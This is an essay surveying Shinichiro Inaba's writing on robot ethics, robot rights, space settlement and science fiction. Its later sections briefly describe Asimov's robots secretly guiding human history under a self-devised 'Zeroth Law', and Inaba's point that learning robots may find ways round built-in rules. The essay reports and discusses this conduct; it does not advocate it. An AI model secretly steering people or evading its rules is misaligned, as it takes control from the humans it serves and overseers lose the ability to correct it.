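# Shinichiro Inaba's online commentary on AI, robots and the human future

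## The blog, the X account and the books

Shinichiro Inaba (稲葉振一郎, born 1963) is a Japanese scholar of social ethics and a professor in the sociology faculty of Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo. Inaba writes on moral and political philosophy, economics, sociology and science fiction, often for students and general readers, and comments on AI, robotics, economics and new books in a long-running blog and on X. Since about 2014, much of Inaba's academic work has dealt with human settlements away from Earth and robots that act on their own judgement, two prospects that Inaba treats as connected.

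Inaba trained in the social sciences, not in philosophy. According to the author's note in the university textbook *社会倫理学講義* (2021) ("Lectures on Social Ethics"), Inaba earned a first degree from Hitotsubashi University's faculty of social sciences, did doctoral coursework in economics at the University of Tokyo, and held teaching posts in economics at Okayama University before moving to Meiji Gakuin. Inaba's entry in KAKEN, the database of Japan's public research grants (*稲葉 振一郎*), lists the Meiji Gakuin professorship for fiscal 2025.

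Inaba tells readers of the textbook not to worry about the word "social" in "social ethics", since the lectures just happened to take place in a sociology department. They cover ethics as a whole, including what moral judgements are, the main theories of right action, and the problems that medicine, the environment, animals and AI raise. Inaba had in mind social science students who would go on to ordinary jobs in business or government.

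The opening lecture is a fair example of how Inaba reasons. Inaba points out that people kill each other every day, yet this does not weaken the rule against killing. Observation alone therefore cannot settle moral questions, and ethics falls to philosophy. Inaba then argues that some concepts must be in place before anyone can use them to investigate anything, and gives "living thing" as an example. A creature from another planet might well be based on water and proteins, as life on Earth is, but it would very probably not share our DNA, so the people who met it would need a new test for being alive. Inaba argues that for the old and new tests both to be tests of *life*, there must be a "definition of the definition" behind them that does not come from experience. The concept "human" works in the same way, and it matters more because human beings are the standard case both of those who give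 moral consideration and of those who receive it.

One can doubt the last step, since scientists might extend an old word to a new case that looked similar enough, without a deeper definition to guide them. Inaba accepts that research keeps revising the concept of life, and claims only that morality has this prior character to some degree. But even this weaker claim leaves the boundary of the human open to revision, and he returns to that boundary repeatedly in the textbook. He asks what makes a being a person in the lecture on medical ethics, takes up the question again in the one on environmental ethics, and devotes part of the one on AI to the rights of artificial humans. The final lecture's title is the question of what human beings are.

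### The online writing

The blog is probably titled 「インタラクティヴ読書ノート別館の別館」 (roughly "Annex to the Annex of the Interactive Reading Notes") and hosted on the Japanese service Hatena. No posts from the blog or X were available to check, so the views described below come from Inaba's books, papers and lectures, and from what colleagues have written about them.

Two pieces that Inaba wrote for online magazines are better documented. In 2011 *SYNODOS JOURNAL*, a Japanese magazine of academic commentary, published his article on "postmodern" theories of education in Japan, which KAKEN lists among the results of a grant on social theory and the design of school systems. In 2014 its sister publication *α-synodos* published his essay on the state of space science fiction, whose title is a question about whether such a genre can still exist.

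The second piece, an essay for a web magazine, belonged to the first stage of an academic project. In the same year, 2014, Inaba published a longer paper in Meiji Gakuin's own journal, *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("Where Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics Cross"). Robot ethics is the study of how people should build and use robots, how robots should act, and what, if anything, people owe them; human enhancement means using technology to change human bodies or minds beyond what health requires. A lecture at Kyoto University followed in January 2015, and a book in 2016. In *宇宙倫理学研究会* ("The Space Ethics Study Group"), a joint report by Kureha (呉羽), Iseda (伊勢田) and colleagues on work up to 2015, Inaba describes both 2014 pieces as tentative and the research as still under way. It is harder to tell whether the blog has also served as an early stage of academic work.

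### The books

The author's note in the 2021 textbook lists fifteen earlier titles. The table adds the textbook and a 2005 study of science fiction manga that appears in the study group's bibliography. The English titles are literal translations.

| Year | Title | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | ナウシカ解読 | Reading *Nausicaä* (enlarged 2019) |
| 1999 | リベラリズムの存在証明 | Proof That Liberalism Exists |
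| 2004 | 経済学という教養 | Economics as General Education (enlarged 2008) |
| 2005 | 「資本」論 | On "Capital" |
| 2005 | オタクの遺伝子 | The Otaku Gene |
| 2006 | モダンのクールダウン | The Cooling Down of the Modern |
| 2008 | 「公共性」論 | On "Publicness" |
| 2009 | 社会学入門 | Introduction to Sociology |
| 2016 | 不平等との闘い | The Fight against Inequality |
| 2016 | 宇宙倫理学入門 | Introduction to Space Ethics |
| 2017 | 政治の理論 | A Theory of Politics |
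| 2018 | 「新自由主義」の妖怪 | The Spectre of "Neoliberalism" |
| 2018 | 社会学はどこから来てどこへ行くのか | Where Does Sociology Come From and Where Is It Going? (co-author) |
| 2019 | 社会学入門・中級編 | Introduction to Sociology: Intermediate |
| 2019 | AI時代の労働の哲学 | The Philosophy of Labour in the Age of AI |
| 2019 | 銀河帝国は必要か？ | Do We Need a Galactic Empire? |
| 2021 | 社会倫理学講義 | Lectures on Social Ethics |

Inaba's books dealt with science fiction from the start. The 1996 book is about *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, Hayao Miyazaki's story of a ruined future Earth, and has a subtitle about the limits of utopia. For the next twenty years, most of the titles concern liberalism, capital, the public sphere and sociology. Robots, AI and space first appear on the covers in 2016.

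*Introduction to Space Ethics* has the subtitle "Does Artificial Intelligence Dream of Space Colonies?", after Philip K. Dick's novel about androids. Hirotsugu Ohba, who belonged to the same study group as Inaba and was to that extent a friendly reader, welcomed the book as timely. Ohba's review, *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』* (2018), quotes the book's guiding question of what kinds of space development, above all space settlement, could be permissible by the liberal moral standards people hold today. Space settlement here means people, or their successors, living permanently away from Earth.

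*The Philosophy of Labour in the Age of AI*, a 224-page book from Kodansha, appears from its title to be Inaba's fullest treatment of work and machines. The AI lecture in *社会倫理学講義* also touches on the subject. It starts with technology already in use, discussing the labour that machines replace as part of what Japanese writers call the third AI boom, which statistical machine learning set off. It then covers the risks of learning systems whose trial and error nobody can see into, followed by machines that do not exist yet: general-purpose AI, artificial persons and their rights, and finally superintelligence. In the headings, Inaba puts question marks on the steps from general-purpose AI to artificial persons and to superintelligence. The textbook came out in March 2021, some twenty months before ChatGPT, so it predates the chatbots that most readers now think of as AI.

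Inaba also explains in its preface that the plan had been to teach the course from somebody else's textbook, but that Inaba had to produce original material instead and later wrote it up as the book. Inaba says the 2009 introduction to sociology contained only what its author wanted to write, while the ethics lectures mostly contain what had to be there. The textbook is therefore a better guide to the questions Inaba thinks a student should face than to Inaba's own answers, although Inaba admits that some personal enthusiasms got in.

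### The space ethics study group

Inaba's best-documented exchanges with other Japanese scholars took place in the space ethics study group (宇宙倫理学研究会) at Kyoto University. Space ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with moral questions about human activity in space. In Japan it grew out of a Kyoto research unit on space that dates from 2008. Most of the unit's members were scientists and engineers, but it also looked for partners in the humanities, and one member, the astrophysicist Hiroaki Isobe, recruited the ethicists Masahiko Mizutani and Tetsuji Iseda. In the group's report, Mizutani recalls that he thought the phrase "space ethics" was a joke when he first heard it. At an early talk with Iseda, he told the audience that the two of them were among the top five researchers in the world in this field. He adds that this was a boast, but that it may have been close to true because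 the field had so few people.

By November 2015 the group had thirteen members, with Iseda as chair and Nobutsugu Kanzaki as deputy. They included specialists in environmental, animal, information, business and robot ethics, an astronomer, and a scholar of international security. Kureha and colleagues write that the group aimed to work out how people ought to live as organisms whose habitat is space. At first, the members planned to meet a few times a year and read what others had written. In July 2015 they held a public reading of *Nobody Owns the Moon*, a book by the British ethicist Tony Milligan, and in August they discussed a UNESCO report on the ethics of space policy and a special issue of the journal *Space Policy*.

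Makoto Kureha's notes on these two meetings record some of the arguments, including one about property. Companies want governments to loosen the rules against private ownership of things in space, but property rights currently depend on a particular state to guarantee them. The members thought that the policy debate had skipped the question of what it would mean to own land where no state has authority.

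Another began when a natural scientist asked why philosophers did not take it for granted that keeping humanity in existence is our highest duty, as many people inside and outside the space community do. The philosophers replied that many of them do not believe any single duty comes first in every case, and that if this one did, individuals might have a duty to have children and states might have a duty to make them do so. The second reply is a strong objection to a duty that overrides everything else, but it does not rule out a weaker duty that sometimes gives way to other claims, which is roughly the position Milligan's book reaches.

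The group had expected to build on foreign research but found very little. Iseda and Kureha therefore gave it some basic tasks: to clarify concepts such as "outer space" and "contact" with aliens, to map the problems, and to decide which of them mattered. They separated near problems, such as military satellites, rocket accidents and space tourism, from far ones, such as the government of colonies, meetings with alien intelligence, and changes in human beings. They planned to work on both at once and to publish the first Japanese collection of papers on the subject.

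Inaba's work deals with the distant future, and Mizutani's opening chapter both credits it and raises an objection that applies to it. Mizutani calls the 2014 work pioneering on whether people may alter their bodies for long stays in space, and on what becomes of children who grow up off Earth and may never be able to live here. But Mizutani also holds that space ethics, as a theory of justice, must first answer those who would rather spend the money on ending absolute poverty, and notes how often supporters of space programmes fall back on words like "dreams" and "romance". An argument about settlers some centuries from now does not answer that objection, since settlement could be permissible and still be a poor use of today's budget.

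Isobe's view is closer to Inaba's. In an earlier essay, which the report summarises, Isobe called the effect of space on human bodies and societies a "grotesque hope". Isobe saw hope in it because scattered settlements could bring back the variety that globalisation is wearing away. It was also grotesque because the new ways of life would threaten current values, and because adapting to space would probably require genetic engineering or cyborg technology that most societies at present consider wrong. Isobe notes the link with Inaba's approach. Inaba makes a similar forecast in his own chapter, where he writes that after several hundred years settlers on asteroids might differ from people on Earth in body as well as in culture.

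After the report, KAKEN lists Inaba as a participant in two more projects with members of the group, one led by Kanzaki on the foundations of space ethics (2016 to 2018) and one led by Kureha on the social impact of space science and technology (2018 to 2022). The results of the first include *Introduction to Space Ethics*. The results of the second include *The Philosophy of Labour in the Age of AI* and *Do We Need a Galactic Empire?*, as well as the textbook. Researchers can list a book under a grant for practical reasons, so these listings are only modest evidence that Inaba thinks of work, robots and space as one subject. Better evidence comes from two conference papers in 2018. Inaba spoke at an applied ethics conference on the "parallelism" between space ethics and robot ethics, and presented a version with "intersection" added to the title at a Dutch-Japanese workshop on the philosophy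 of technology.

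## Should robots with human-level autonomy be built?

On 15 May 2015, Inaba gave a lecture titled *宇宙倫理学の試み* ("An Attempt at Space Ethics") to students in a course on the frontiers of science and engineering at Kochi University of Technology. Despite the title, Inaba began with robots. The slides condense part of the 2014 paper on where space ethics and robot ethics overlap, and they omit many steps that the paper includes.

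Inaba limits the discussion to intelligent robots with human-level autonomy, and adds that nobody knows whether they can be built. The 2014 paper describes such a robot as one that nobody operates or orders about. It judges for itself what it should do or wants to do, and then does it. A drone that finds its own way to a target falls well short of this, because somebody else picked the target.

Inaba then asks separately whether such a robot is possible in principle, whether engineers could build one, whether it would be worth building, and whether anyone ought to build it. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. Inaba says only that nobody has shown that such a robot is impossible in principle. He says that we do not know whether building one is feasible or worthwhile.

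The remark about feasibility is more than eleven years old, and AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have improved a lot since. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best system's success rate on whole freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models earned an average of 65% of the marks on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. People chose the tasks in these tests, so the results show how capable the agents are but are much weaker evidence of whether they could set their own aims.

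### The objection from practical robotics

Inaba reports that quite a few roboticists, especially those who work on practical machines, think that nobody should build a robot with human-level autonomy even if it were possible, and that there would be little point in it anyway. They argue that the most efficient way to get human work done is to have humans do it. Inaba cites *ロボット創造学入門* ("Introduction to Robot Creation"), a book for young readers by the engineer Shigeo Hirose.

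Hirose makes a related point in a short paper, *ロボットとは何か* ("What Is a Robot?"). Engineers often start by copying nature and end up with a quite different shape. Attempts to imitate birds led to fixed wings and propellers, and machine tools that began as imitations of handwork now look nothing like hands. If a robot is defined as a machine that imitates a living thing, a robot that improved in this way would stop being a robot. In the accompanying slides, Hirose complains that a dictionary definition that mentions human form puts robots at odds with how technology naturally develops. He prefers to define a robot as a "future machine" with the functions of living things.

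This is an argument against copying the human body, not against human-like abilities. Hirose expects machines to gain more of these abilities, such as cars being able to steer themselves and talk with the driver. Someone could accept the argument and still want a robot with a human-like mind in a body suited to its job.

The efficiency argument, which Inaba takes up in his part of the study group's report, goes further because it concerns what such a mind would be for. Even if mass-produced, he suggests, a robot with consciousness and free will might cost as much as raising and educating a person. Its owners would also have to treat it as a person, so they could not throw it away on a dangerous job. It might therefore have no "comparative advantage" over ordinary people or mindless machines. In economics, a producer has a comparative advantage in work for which it gives up less other work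 than its competitors would. By that definition, every producer has a comparative advantage in something, so the worry has to be that the robot's advantage would never repay the cost of making it.

That depends on a guess about costs, which could be wrong. Parents and schools have to pay to educate each child, but if engineers could copy a finished robot mind, they would pay for its education only once. The 2014 paper allows that a robot's mind might move from one body to another, and copying is not a large step from there. But each copy would presumably be a person too, so saving money this way would also mean being accountable to more people.

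### Why a robot would need company

Inaba next asks whether someone could build a robot with human-level autonomy that did not resemble a human. He thinks this would probably be difficult and that success would bring serious problems of its own.

Inaba's argument rests on what a robot would need to reach the human level. At minimum, it would need a society, meaning a network of many other robots and people who interact with it. According to the 2014 paper, a being develops reason and a sense of self through contact with others who have them, and would have little use for them without such contact. Robots of any one type might be too few to form a society, and they would have to work with other robots and with people in any case. They would therefore need to speak human languages and use body language, which is easier with a body of roughly human size and shape. A robot with human intelligence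 and feelings but no such resemblance would become what Inaba calls a "monster".

There are two claims here, and I find the first more convincing than the second.

The claim that a mind needs company is more plausible than the claim that its companions must have similar bodies. People keep up friendships for years by letter or telephone without seeing each other. Inaba also offers a way around the difficulty, taken from *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's manga based on a story by Osamu Tezuka. Many of its combat and construction robots have a large body for work and a second, human-looking one for everyday life at home. If that is possible, the working body can have any shape, provided the robot also has some way of living among people. The part of the "monster" problem that remains is moral, since it would be wrong to make a being that needs company and then shut it out.

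Inaba concludes that there is a reasonable case for giving practical robots no minds, or at most minds at the level of the higher animals. On this view, fully autonomous robots are an impractical luxury. He does not say that nobody may ever build one, and according to the 2014 paper, the research could yield much knowledge and technology with other uses.

### What the makers would owe

According to the lecture, if somebody builds a robot with human-level autonomy anyway, it would probably have to receive human-level treatment in law and morals. Its moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, would come from what it can do, regardless of what it is made of.

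The 2014 paper deals only briefly with how anyone would know that a machine had reached human-level autonomy. If people cannot help treating the finished machine as a human being, Inaba writes, we may take it to be about as intelligent and free as one. This resembles what philosophers call the relational approach to robots. Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), explains that its supporters want to avoid an unpromising search for facts about whether a robot is conscious or can feel. But people may pass a machine too easily on Inaba's test. Hirose calls robots machines that invite empathy, and blames this for false hopes and later disappointment among companies. Inaba also ties rights to responsibility, so a robot that nobody could hold responsible for its acts would have no rights in the strict sense, though its owner should still look after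 its welfare.

If a robot had rights, nobody could buy it as property without accepting slavery, and its manufacturer could not own it either. The manufacturer could free it on the day it was finished, but it is unclear who would then pay for it. Inaba thinks this problem is mild for the first few prototypes, whose developers would raise them carefully and partly at public expense, but becomes serious once factories can produce large numbers.

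Inaba's solution is to treat the robots as children. People have children for many reasons, including support in old age and an heir for the family business. Parents may hope for these things and steer a child towards them, but they may not force the child. Inaba suggests that people might similarly have temporary custody of an autonomous robot, on condition that they later set it free.

In a supplement to the same paper, Inaba proposes terms that are harsher for the robot. The owner may make it work until the investment has paid off. After that, if the robot wants its freedom and others judge it capable, the owner should give up ownership and offer an ordinary contract. Inaba compares this with indentured service and even debt slavery, which fits badly with the comparison to children. Children do not have to work off the cost of their upbringing before they may leave home, and an owner who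 kept the accounts would have every reason to prolong the debt. Inaba recognizes this danger and writes that the goodwill of owners alone would not keep the arrangement stable, so the robots would have to demand their rights. Even then, he expects some cases of abuse worse than those that slaves, servants and children have suffered.

Inaba doubts that makers could avoid these problems by building in obedience. People would want an autonomous robot to take over complicated work that calls for judgement, and a robot with that much judgement can also use it against its owner's wishes. Designers can install rules, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, but a robot that learns from experience may find ways round them, as people find loopholes in the law.

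### A probe too far away to steer

Inaba tests the reasoning on the case of deep space. A human-level robot is justified only if some work cannot be done by remote control, is too fast for human nerves even in a modified body, and needs judgement on the spot. Distance is the clearest obstacle to remote control. Signals take minutes or hours to cross the solar system, and an exchange with a probe at a star ten light years away would take twenty years.

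Even so, most space missions don't need robots with human-level autonomy. Robots already do most of the scientific exploration of deep space without anything like it, and Inaba thinks they are good enough for science. His one exception is what he calls active SETI, travelling to another star to look for intelligent life, which would make sense only after observers on Earth had found a strong candidate.

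The 2014 paper describes where ordinary programming would no longer be enough for an interstellar probe. Engineers could plan the approach and orbit in advance from telescope observations. Moving about on the surface would be harder, and meeting intelligent beings hardest of all. Observers on Earth could probably detect a civilisation that used radio, but not a pre-industrial one. A cautious probe could wait in orbit for years or decades for instructions, but not once it had landed and made contact. A human crew would cope better, but even the nearest stars are centuries away at a few per cent of the speed of light. Such a mission might therefore justify building a robot with human-level autonomy.

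Whether anyone ought to build it for the mission is a separate question, because the mission is one-way. Among billions of people, some would always volunteer, and they can take responsibility for that choice, but a robot made for the mission has never had another life to choose. Inaba calls it paradoxical that we should have to be more careful with robots than with people, and explains that the robots would be in our care, like children. If a robot did volunteer, as it would have to, it would suit the mission better than any human because engineers could modify it much more freely. In the 2014 paper, Inaba adds that the question is not whether the mission is worth the money, because the robot has rights that nobody may limit without its agreement or proper compensation.

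Inaba's argument is weak on what counts as volunteering. Engineers who can shape what a robot wants could give it a love of long solitary journeys and then ask for its consent. Inaba rules out a machine designed for one purpose, but his comparison with parents and children allows steering, and it is hard to say where steering a robot's character ends and manufacturing its consent begins. A society already full of varied, independent robots would produce volunteers naturally, but he says that setting one up for the sake of the space programme would be incompatible with liberal politics.

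The example also seems to conflict with the 2014 paper's condition that a robot must live in human society both to acquire personhood and to keep it. A lone probe would leave that society for centuries, and would need its human judgement most when it had been alone the longest. Perhaps memories of company would be enough, as they are for a castaway, or perhaps the ship would have to carry a crew of robots, in which case the mission would need many volunteers instead of one.

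### Between person and thing

Inaba gives artificial persons a lot of attention but does not expect many of them, because anyone who wants a new person around can have or adopt a child. He predicts that most "autonomous" robots will stay at about the level of working animals or pets. Like a sheepdog, such a robot would do skilled work on its own but could not sign a contract or answer for its mistakes in court.

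He suspects that these robots will pose harder ethical problems than artificial persons would. We know how to treat a person, at least in theory, and the treatment of a plain tool raises no ethical question. Modern law sorts everything into persons and things, and animals have never fitted well into either group. Inaba thinks that an ethics for animal-level robots would have to focus on care, training and the character of the people who keep them, rather than on rights and duties. The classification of robots is still in dispute. *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Are Robots Persons, Things or Something Else?"; Shimizu, 2025) reviews a 2023 book in which the philosopher David Gunkel questions the existing categories.

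Keeping robots at the animal level also requires a way to tell where that level ends. Inaba's test is whether people cannot help treating the machine as human, and it works only on a machine that already exists. A maker who intended to stop short of building a person might learn only afterwards that the robot had become one, and would by then already have a guardian's duties towards it.

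## Science fiction, prediction and the settlement of space

Inaba opens the 2014 paper by asking why scientific attempts to predict the future so rarely succeed. The answer explains why he then discusses novels for several pages in a paper on ethics.

Scientists often treat what they study as a system that changes over time, and describe it with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity is changing given the present values of all the quantities. They then use the starting values to predict the system's path. Few such equations have exact solutions, but Inaba's objection is that in living things and societies, new elements seem to appear along the way. Some really are new, while others were there from the start but too small to matter. In both cases the number of variables grows during the process, so equations written for the original variables can no longer describe it.

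Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner in 1890 wants to forecast how many horses a town will have in 1920. The town has 1,000 horses, and the number grows steadily at 5% a year. If *h* is the number of horses, the rule is d*h*/d*t* = 0.05*h*, and the forecast is 1,000 × e^1.5, or about 4,500 horses. Then cars arrive and the horses disappear. Adding cars to the equations in 1890, with a rule that their number grows in proportion to how many are already on the road, would not have changed the forecast, because a number that starts at zero and grows in proportion to itself stays at zero. The planner would also have needed a switch that brings in the first cars in, say, 1900, and anyone who knew enough to write that switch would already have known the answer.

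Inaba calls such a switch a "hidden variable" that controls the number of variables. He compares putting it in beforehand to fixing a match while posing as God, and accepts it only in models of what has already happened. A forecaster could reply that a model can allow for surprises without specifying them, for instance by assuming that a major invention appears at random about once every twenty years. That would widen the planner's range of outcomes, but it would not show whether the next invention would replace horses or cure their diseases.

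Inaba therefore gives up on calculating the path and settles for a rough idea of the "space of possibilities", meaning which factors could matter and where they might lead. He thinks research does this better than fiction. But most people want to know what some particular future would be like, and a novelist can take one interesting point in that space and describe it vividly. Brian David Johnson uses the term "science fiction prototyping" for a version of this method used in product development. Inaba thinks reading a novel as a forecast is mostly pointless, though a good novel can give readers a sense of the wider space around its story.

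The argument implies, though Inaba does not spell this out, that a map of possible futures has some of the same gaps as the equations. If nobody in 1890 could have listed the car as a variable, nobody could have put it in the space of possibilities either. Novelists may be most useful here, because they can suggest variables that researchers have not thought of.

In the paper's supplement, Inaba draws on two novels by Greg Egan. In *Permutation City*, the dead live on as software copies and pay for computing time out of their investments. Even the richest run at less than a tenth of human speed, so they cannot earn a living in the outside world. In *Diaspora*, software people think far faster than humans and need nothing from them. Inaba imagines a world in between, where the copies are fast enough to work but depend on others to maintain their hardware. They could process data, operate robots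 or play characters in a simulated theme park.

Inaba then asks what would happen if artificial people came to outnumber and outperform natural ones. Natural people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but he ends the supplement by asking, without answering, what that would be. A comparative advantage means they would have something worth trading, but they might not earn enough from it to live on.

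### From settlement to altered bodies

Inaba begins the main argument of his 2014 paper with the question of who would want to leave Earth. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed huge orbiting colonies to relieve overpopulation. Inaba answers that population growth has slowed sharply and will probably level off this century or next. He does not expect wealth from asteroids to restart it, because modern societies have tended to spend productivity gains on higher living standards and education instead of on more children. That leaves mainly people who want to live apart and build their own community.

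For a lasting colony, Inaba favours a hollowed-out asteroid. The rock would block radiation and supply ore, and the colony could export goods without lifting them out of a planet's gravity. The mine might last from a few decades to a few centuries. Towing the asteroid to the Moon's distance would be enormously expensive, but radio messages would reach Earth within a second or two. Leaving it in its own orbit would be much cheaper, but messages would take minutes, so communication would be more like exchanging letters than conversation. In his part of the study group's report, Inaba points out that living so far apart would reverse a very old trend. People spread across the Earth in prehistory, but trade, empire and industry have mostly drawn them together since the first cities.

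Inaba expects space settlers to grow apart from people on Earth, partly because they would be isolated. They might also have trouble reproducing Earth's air, water and microbes, and find it easier to change themselves. Inaba takes the extreme case from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined plants and eventually people that could live in a vacuum. Such people could not have children with us or share our food, and one side would need protective suits to meet the other. To keep humanity a single species, settlers would have to rebuild Earth's conditions wherever they went, and Inaba doubts that this would ever be worthwhile.

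Inaba concludes that people who want to stay roughly as they are should limit themselves to research and mining in space rather than plan to live there permanently. He thinks settlement becomes more realistic if people are willing to change, but human enhancement then has to be justified too.

Inaba argues that building a robot with a person's mind for space work, instead of altering a human being for it, raises almost the same moral question. An adult can agree to an alteration after learning what it involves, but a child whose genes engineers chose before birth had no chance to agree, and neither did a robot made for a one-way mission to another star.

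Even with consent, enhancement might not save money. A person with a body made for an asteroid would probably fit badly into ordinary society, and Inaba counts the cost of compensating them against the savings on life support. That cost would fall if many people had already altered their bodies for other reasons, including amusement. In the study group's report, he suggests that a society of this kind, or one that already had autonomous robots, might be keen to settle space. But he refuses to recommend creating such a society in order to settle space, for the same liberal reasons he gives in the case of robots.

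Inaba states the premise behind all this only near the end of the 2014 paper. He assumes that markets, the rule of law and equal basic rights will survive, and he means this both as a moral standard and as a factual expectation. The expectation is bold, because he has just given up on prediction, yet he expects politics to stay broadly the same over many centuries while human bodies change. Inaba admits some doubt, questioning whether today's societies are liberal enough and warning that forced labour could return at remote outposts, where nobody could easily watch or help.

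### The answer in *Introduction to Space Ethics*

The 2016 book *宇宙倫理学入門* starts from this premise to examine what kinds of settlement would be permissible. According to Ohba's review, it moves from liberalism to space colonies, the meaning of settlement, travel between stars, and robots, then returns to the present with chapters on science fiction and, again, liberalism.

Ohba concentrates on the question and its premises. The best sources for the answer are two later papers in which Inaba looks back at the book. In the research note *世代間倫理の論じ方* ("How to Discuss Ethics between Generations"), he calls his position fairly sceptical. People may go into space for knowledge or resources, but machines would do most of the work, and conservation on Earth would be a cheaper and surer response to shortages than moving away. In *「コンタクト・パラドックス」とその同類たち* ("The 'Contact Paradox' and Its Relatives"), Inaba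 expects future bases to resemble polar stations and oil rigs rather than grow into lasting towns. Nobody yet knows how to run a sealed, self-sufficient ecosystem, and settlers would have to give up most of the benefits of instant communication.

This is mainly a forecast of what free people would choose, whereas the book's question was what is permissible. The two are connected because a liberal society would need volunteers. But a few people might still volunteer, and their children would not have chosen the life they were born into. According to the study group's report, Tony Milligan raises this problem for ships on which whole generations would live and die before arrival.

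Ohba praises Inaba for extending applied ethics into the far future and for connecting space with AI. His main doubts are about liberalism, but he also thinks the book is too narrow to be called an introduction. He would have preferred the title "The Ethics of Space Settlement" or some discussion of more familiar topics.

Ohba argues that liberalism is not the only force shaping real liberal states, and that nationalism has done more than liberalism to drive space programmes. This is a good objection to a forecast based on what individuals want. Inaba can partly answer it, since he also considers public projects that a government adopts lawfully in the contact paper. A liberal government could build a base for prestige, but it could not order families to live there.

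Ohba also points out that liberalism restrains governments but leaves private groups free to act. Enthusiasts and companies might settle space anyway and set rules that favour whoever arrives first. Inaba's points about cost and discomfort apply to these groups too, but do not show that the first settlers would treat later arrivals fairly.

Finally, Ohba wonders whether liberalism will eventually stop being viable. One person can kill everyone on a spacecraft by making a hole in the hull, so the freedoms people have on Earth might not work there. Inaba is not known to have replied to the review, but he has since revised the book's argument in ways that are relevant to it.

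In the contact paper, Inaba concedes that the argument may contain a vicious circle. The 2016 book suggested that enhanced people or autonomous machines might settle space voluntarily. But large-scale settlement would need many of them to exist first, and Inaba now finds it hard to see who would want them for any purpose other than settling space. This seems too pessimistic about enhancement, since the 2014 paper imagined people altering themselves for fun. More plausibly, the changes people want on Earth would be of little use on an asteroid.

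Inaba does not rule out space settlement as a big business, because modern inventors often make things that nobody has asked for and create the demand afterwards. This fits the argument about prediction, since demand that does not exist yet is the kind of variable that a forecast leaves out.

He then suggests reading the 2016 book more hopefully, as a picture of humanity's descendants, some of them machines, branching into groups that find one another strange. A civilisation on a single planet cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that destroys it, but scattered groups that still shared knowledge could learn from each other's disasters, provided they did not endanger each other.

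### Asimov's robots and the galaxy

In *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, Inaba (2023) returns to what novels can contribute to ethics. Under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

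In Asimov's early stories, robots are finished products, and one that behaves unexpectedly has usually malfunctioned. The later robots learn, and ask who counts as human and what protecting people requires. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), two of them arrive at a "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity as a whole and overrides the other laws. Because humanity is an abstraction, the robots have to judge what is good for it. They guide history in secret, decide that their help is making people weak, and withdraw, although one of them, Daneel, stays on as a hidden guardian. Inaba finds in these stories current concerns about unpredictable machines, the moral status of artificial persons, and rule by a superior intelligence.

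Inaba finds Asimov's galactic empire less useful for space ethics. Its ships travel faster than light, which makes the galaxy small enough for unchanged humans to settle, and the early books largely retell the fall of Rome. But he notices a choice that Asimov hardly discusses. Some characters colonise the galaxy with robots and others without them, while the few, very comfortable people of the planet Solaria stay at home.

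Suppose 10,000 Solarians each have a happiness of 9, and a quadrillion citizens of the empire each have 5. Average utilitarianism, which aims for the most happiness per person, favours Solaria. Total utilitarianism, which adds everyone's happiness together, favours the empire by a vast margin.

Inaba prefers the empire because of its diversity. More people in more varied surroundings would produce more art, science and technology, which in the long run would also raise happiness per person. If the larger society ends up with the higher average, both the total and average views favour it, so this does not count in favour of the total view over the average one, as he suggests it could. The benefit also depends on ideas spreading, which would be slow between stars.

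In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the last novel in the story's chronology, the hero decides that all humanity should merge into one mind, Galaxia, to be ready for rivals from other galaxies. Inaba takes the idea seriously and considers Derek Parfit's view that a person consists of smaller pieces of consciousness. If so, a merger might combine people's experiences without destroying them. Inaba still rejects Galaxia, because it would sacrifice diversity and because a utilitarian should care about the aliens too. He adds that in the real universe the speed of light rules out a mind the size of a galaxy, so the realistic choice is between one tightly integrated planet and a loose network of distant communities.

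Inaba argues that recent space fiction has moved towards such networks, and towards people very unlike us. Writers now take account of radiation, distance and the failure to find alien signals. In *Diaspora*, a thousand ships each carry a copy of an entire software community. The community needs no air or food, and sleeps until there is something interesting to see. Heroes in the newer fiction become strange themselves, rather than meeting strange beings in space as older heroes did. Inaba's lesson for ethics is that full-scale settlement would put human identity in question, and that people should think about this before they begin.

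The novels are weak evidence that settlers would have to change. Inaba chose the examples, and he mentions exceptions such as Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy. He also attributes the trend partly to developments in science, so the fiction does not independently confirm the science. It can still show what such a change might be like, which is the role he gave it in 2014.

The clearest change from Inaba's earlier work concerns the motive for leaving Earth. In 2014 and 2016, he treated the loss of instant communication as a strong reason to stay. At the end of the Asimov article, he suggests that an integrated society might become totalitarian, and that fear of this could drive people into space, where the delay in communication would protect them. The article's first draft dates from January 2019. According to the research note, Inaba made a similar qualification that year in *Do We Need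 a Galactic Empire?*, while accepting that the practical difficulties remained.

Settlers who fled a controlling society on Earth would be out of its rulers' reach, but they could become dependent on whoever ran their air supply. The study group's report summarises a 1988 article by F. C. Young, who compared space colonies to company towns whose workers cannot leave if the company controls the ships. Inaba raises a similar concern in his own warning about forced labour at remote outposts.
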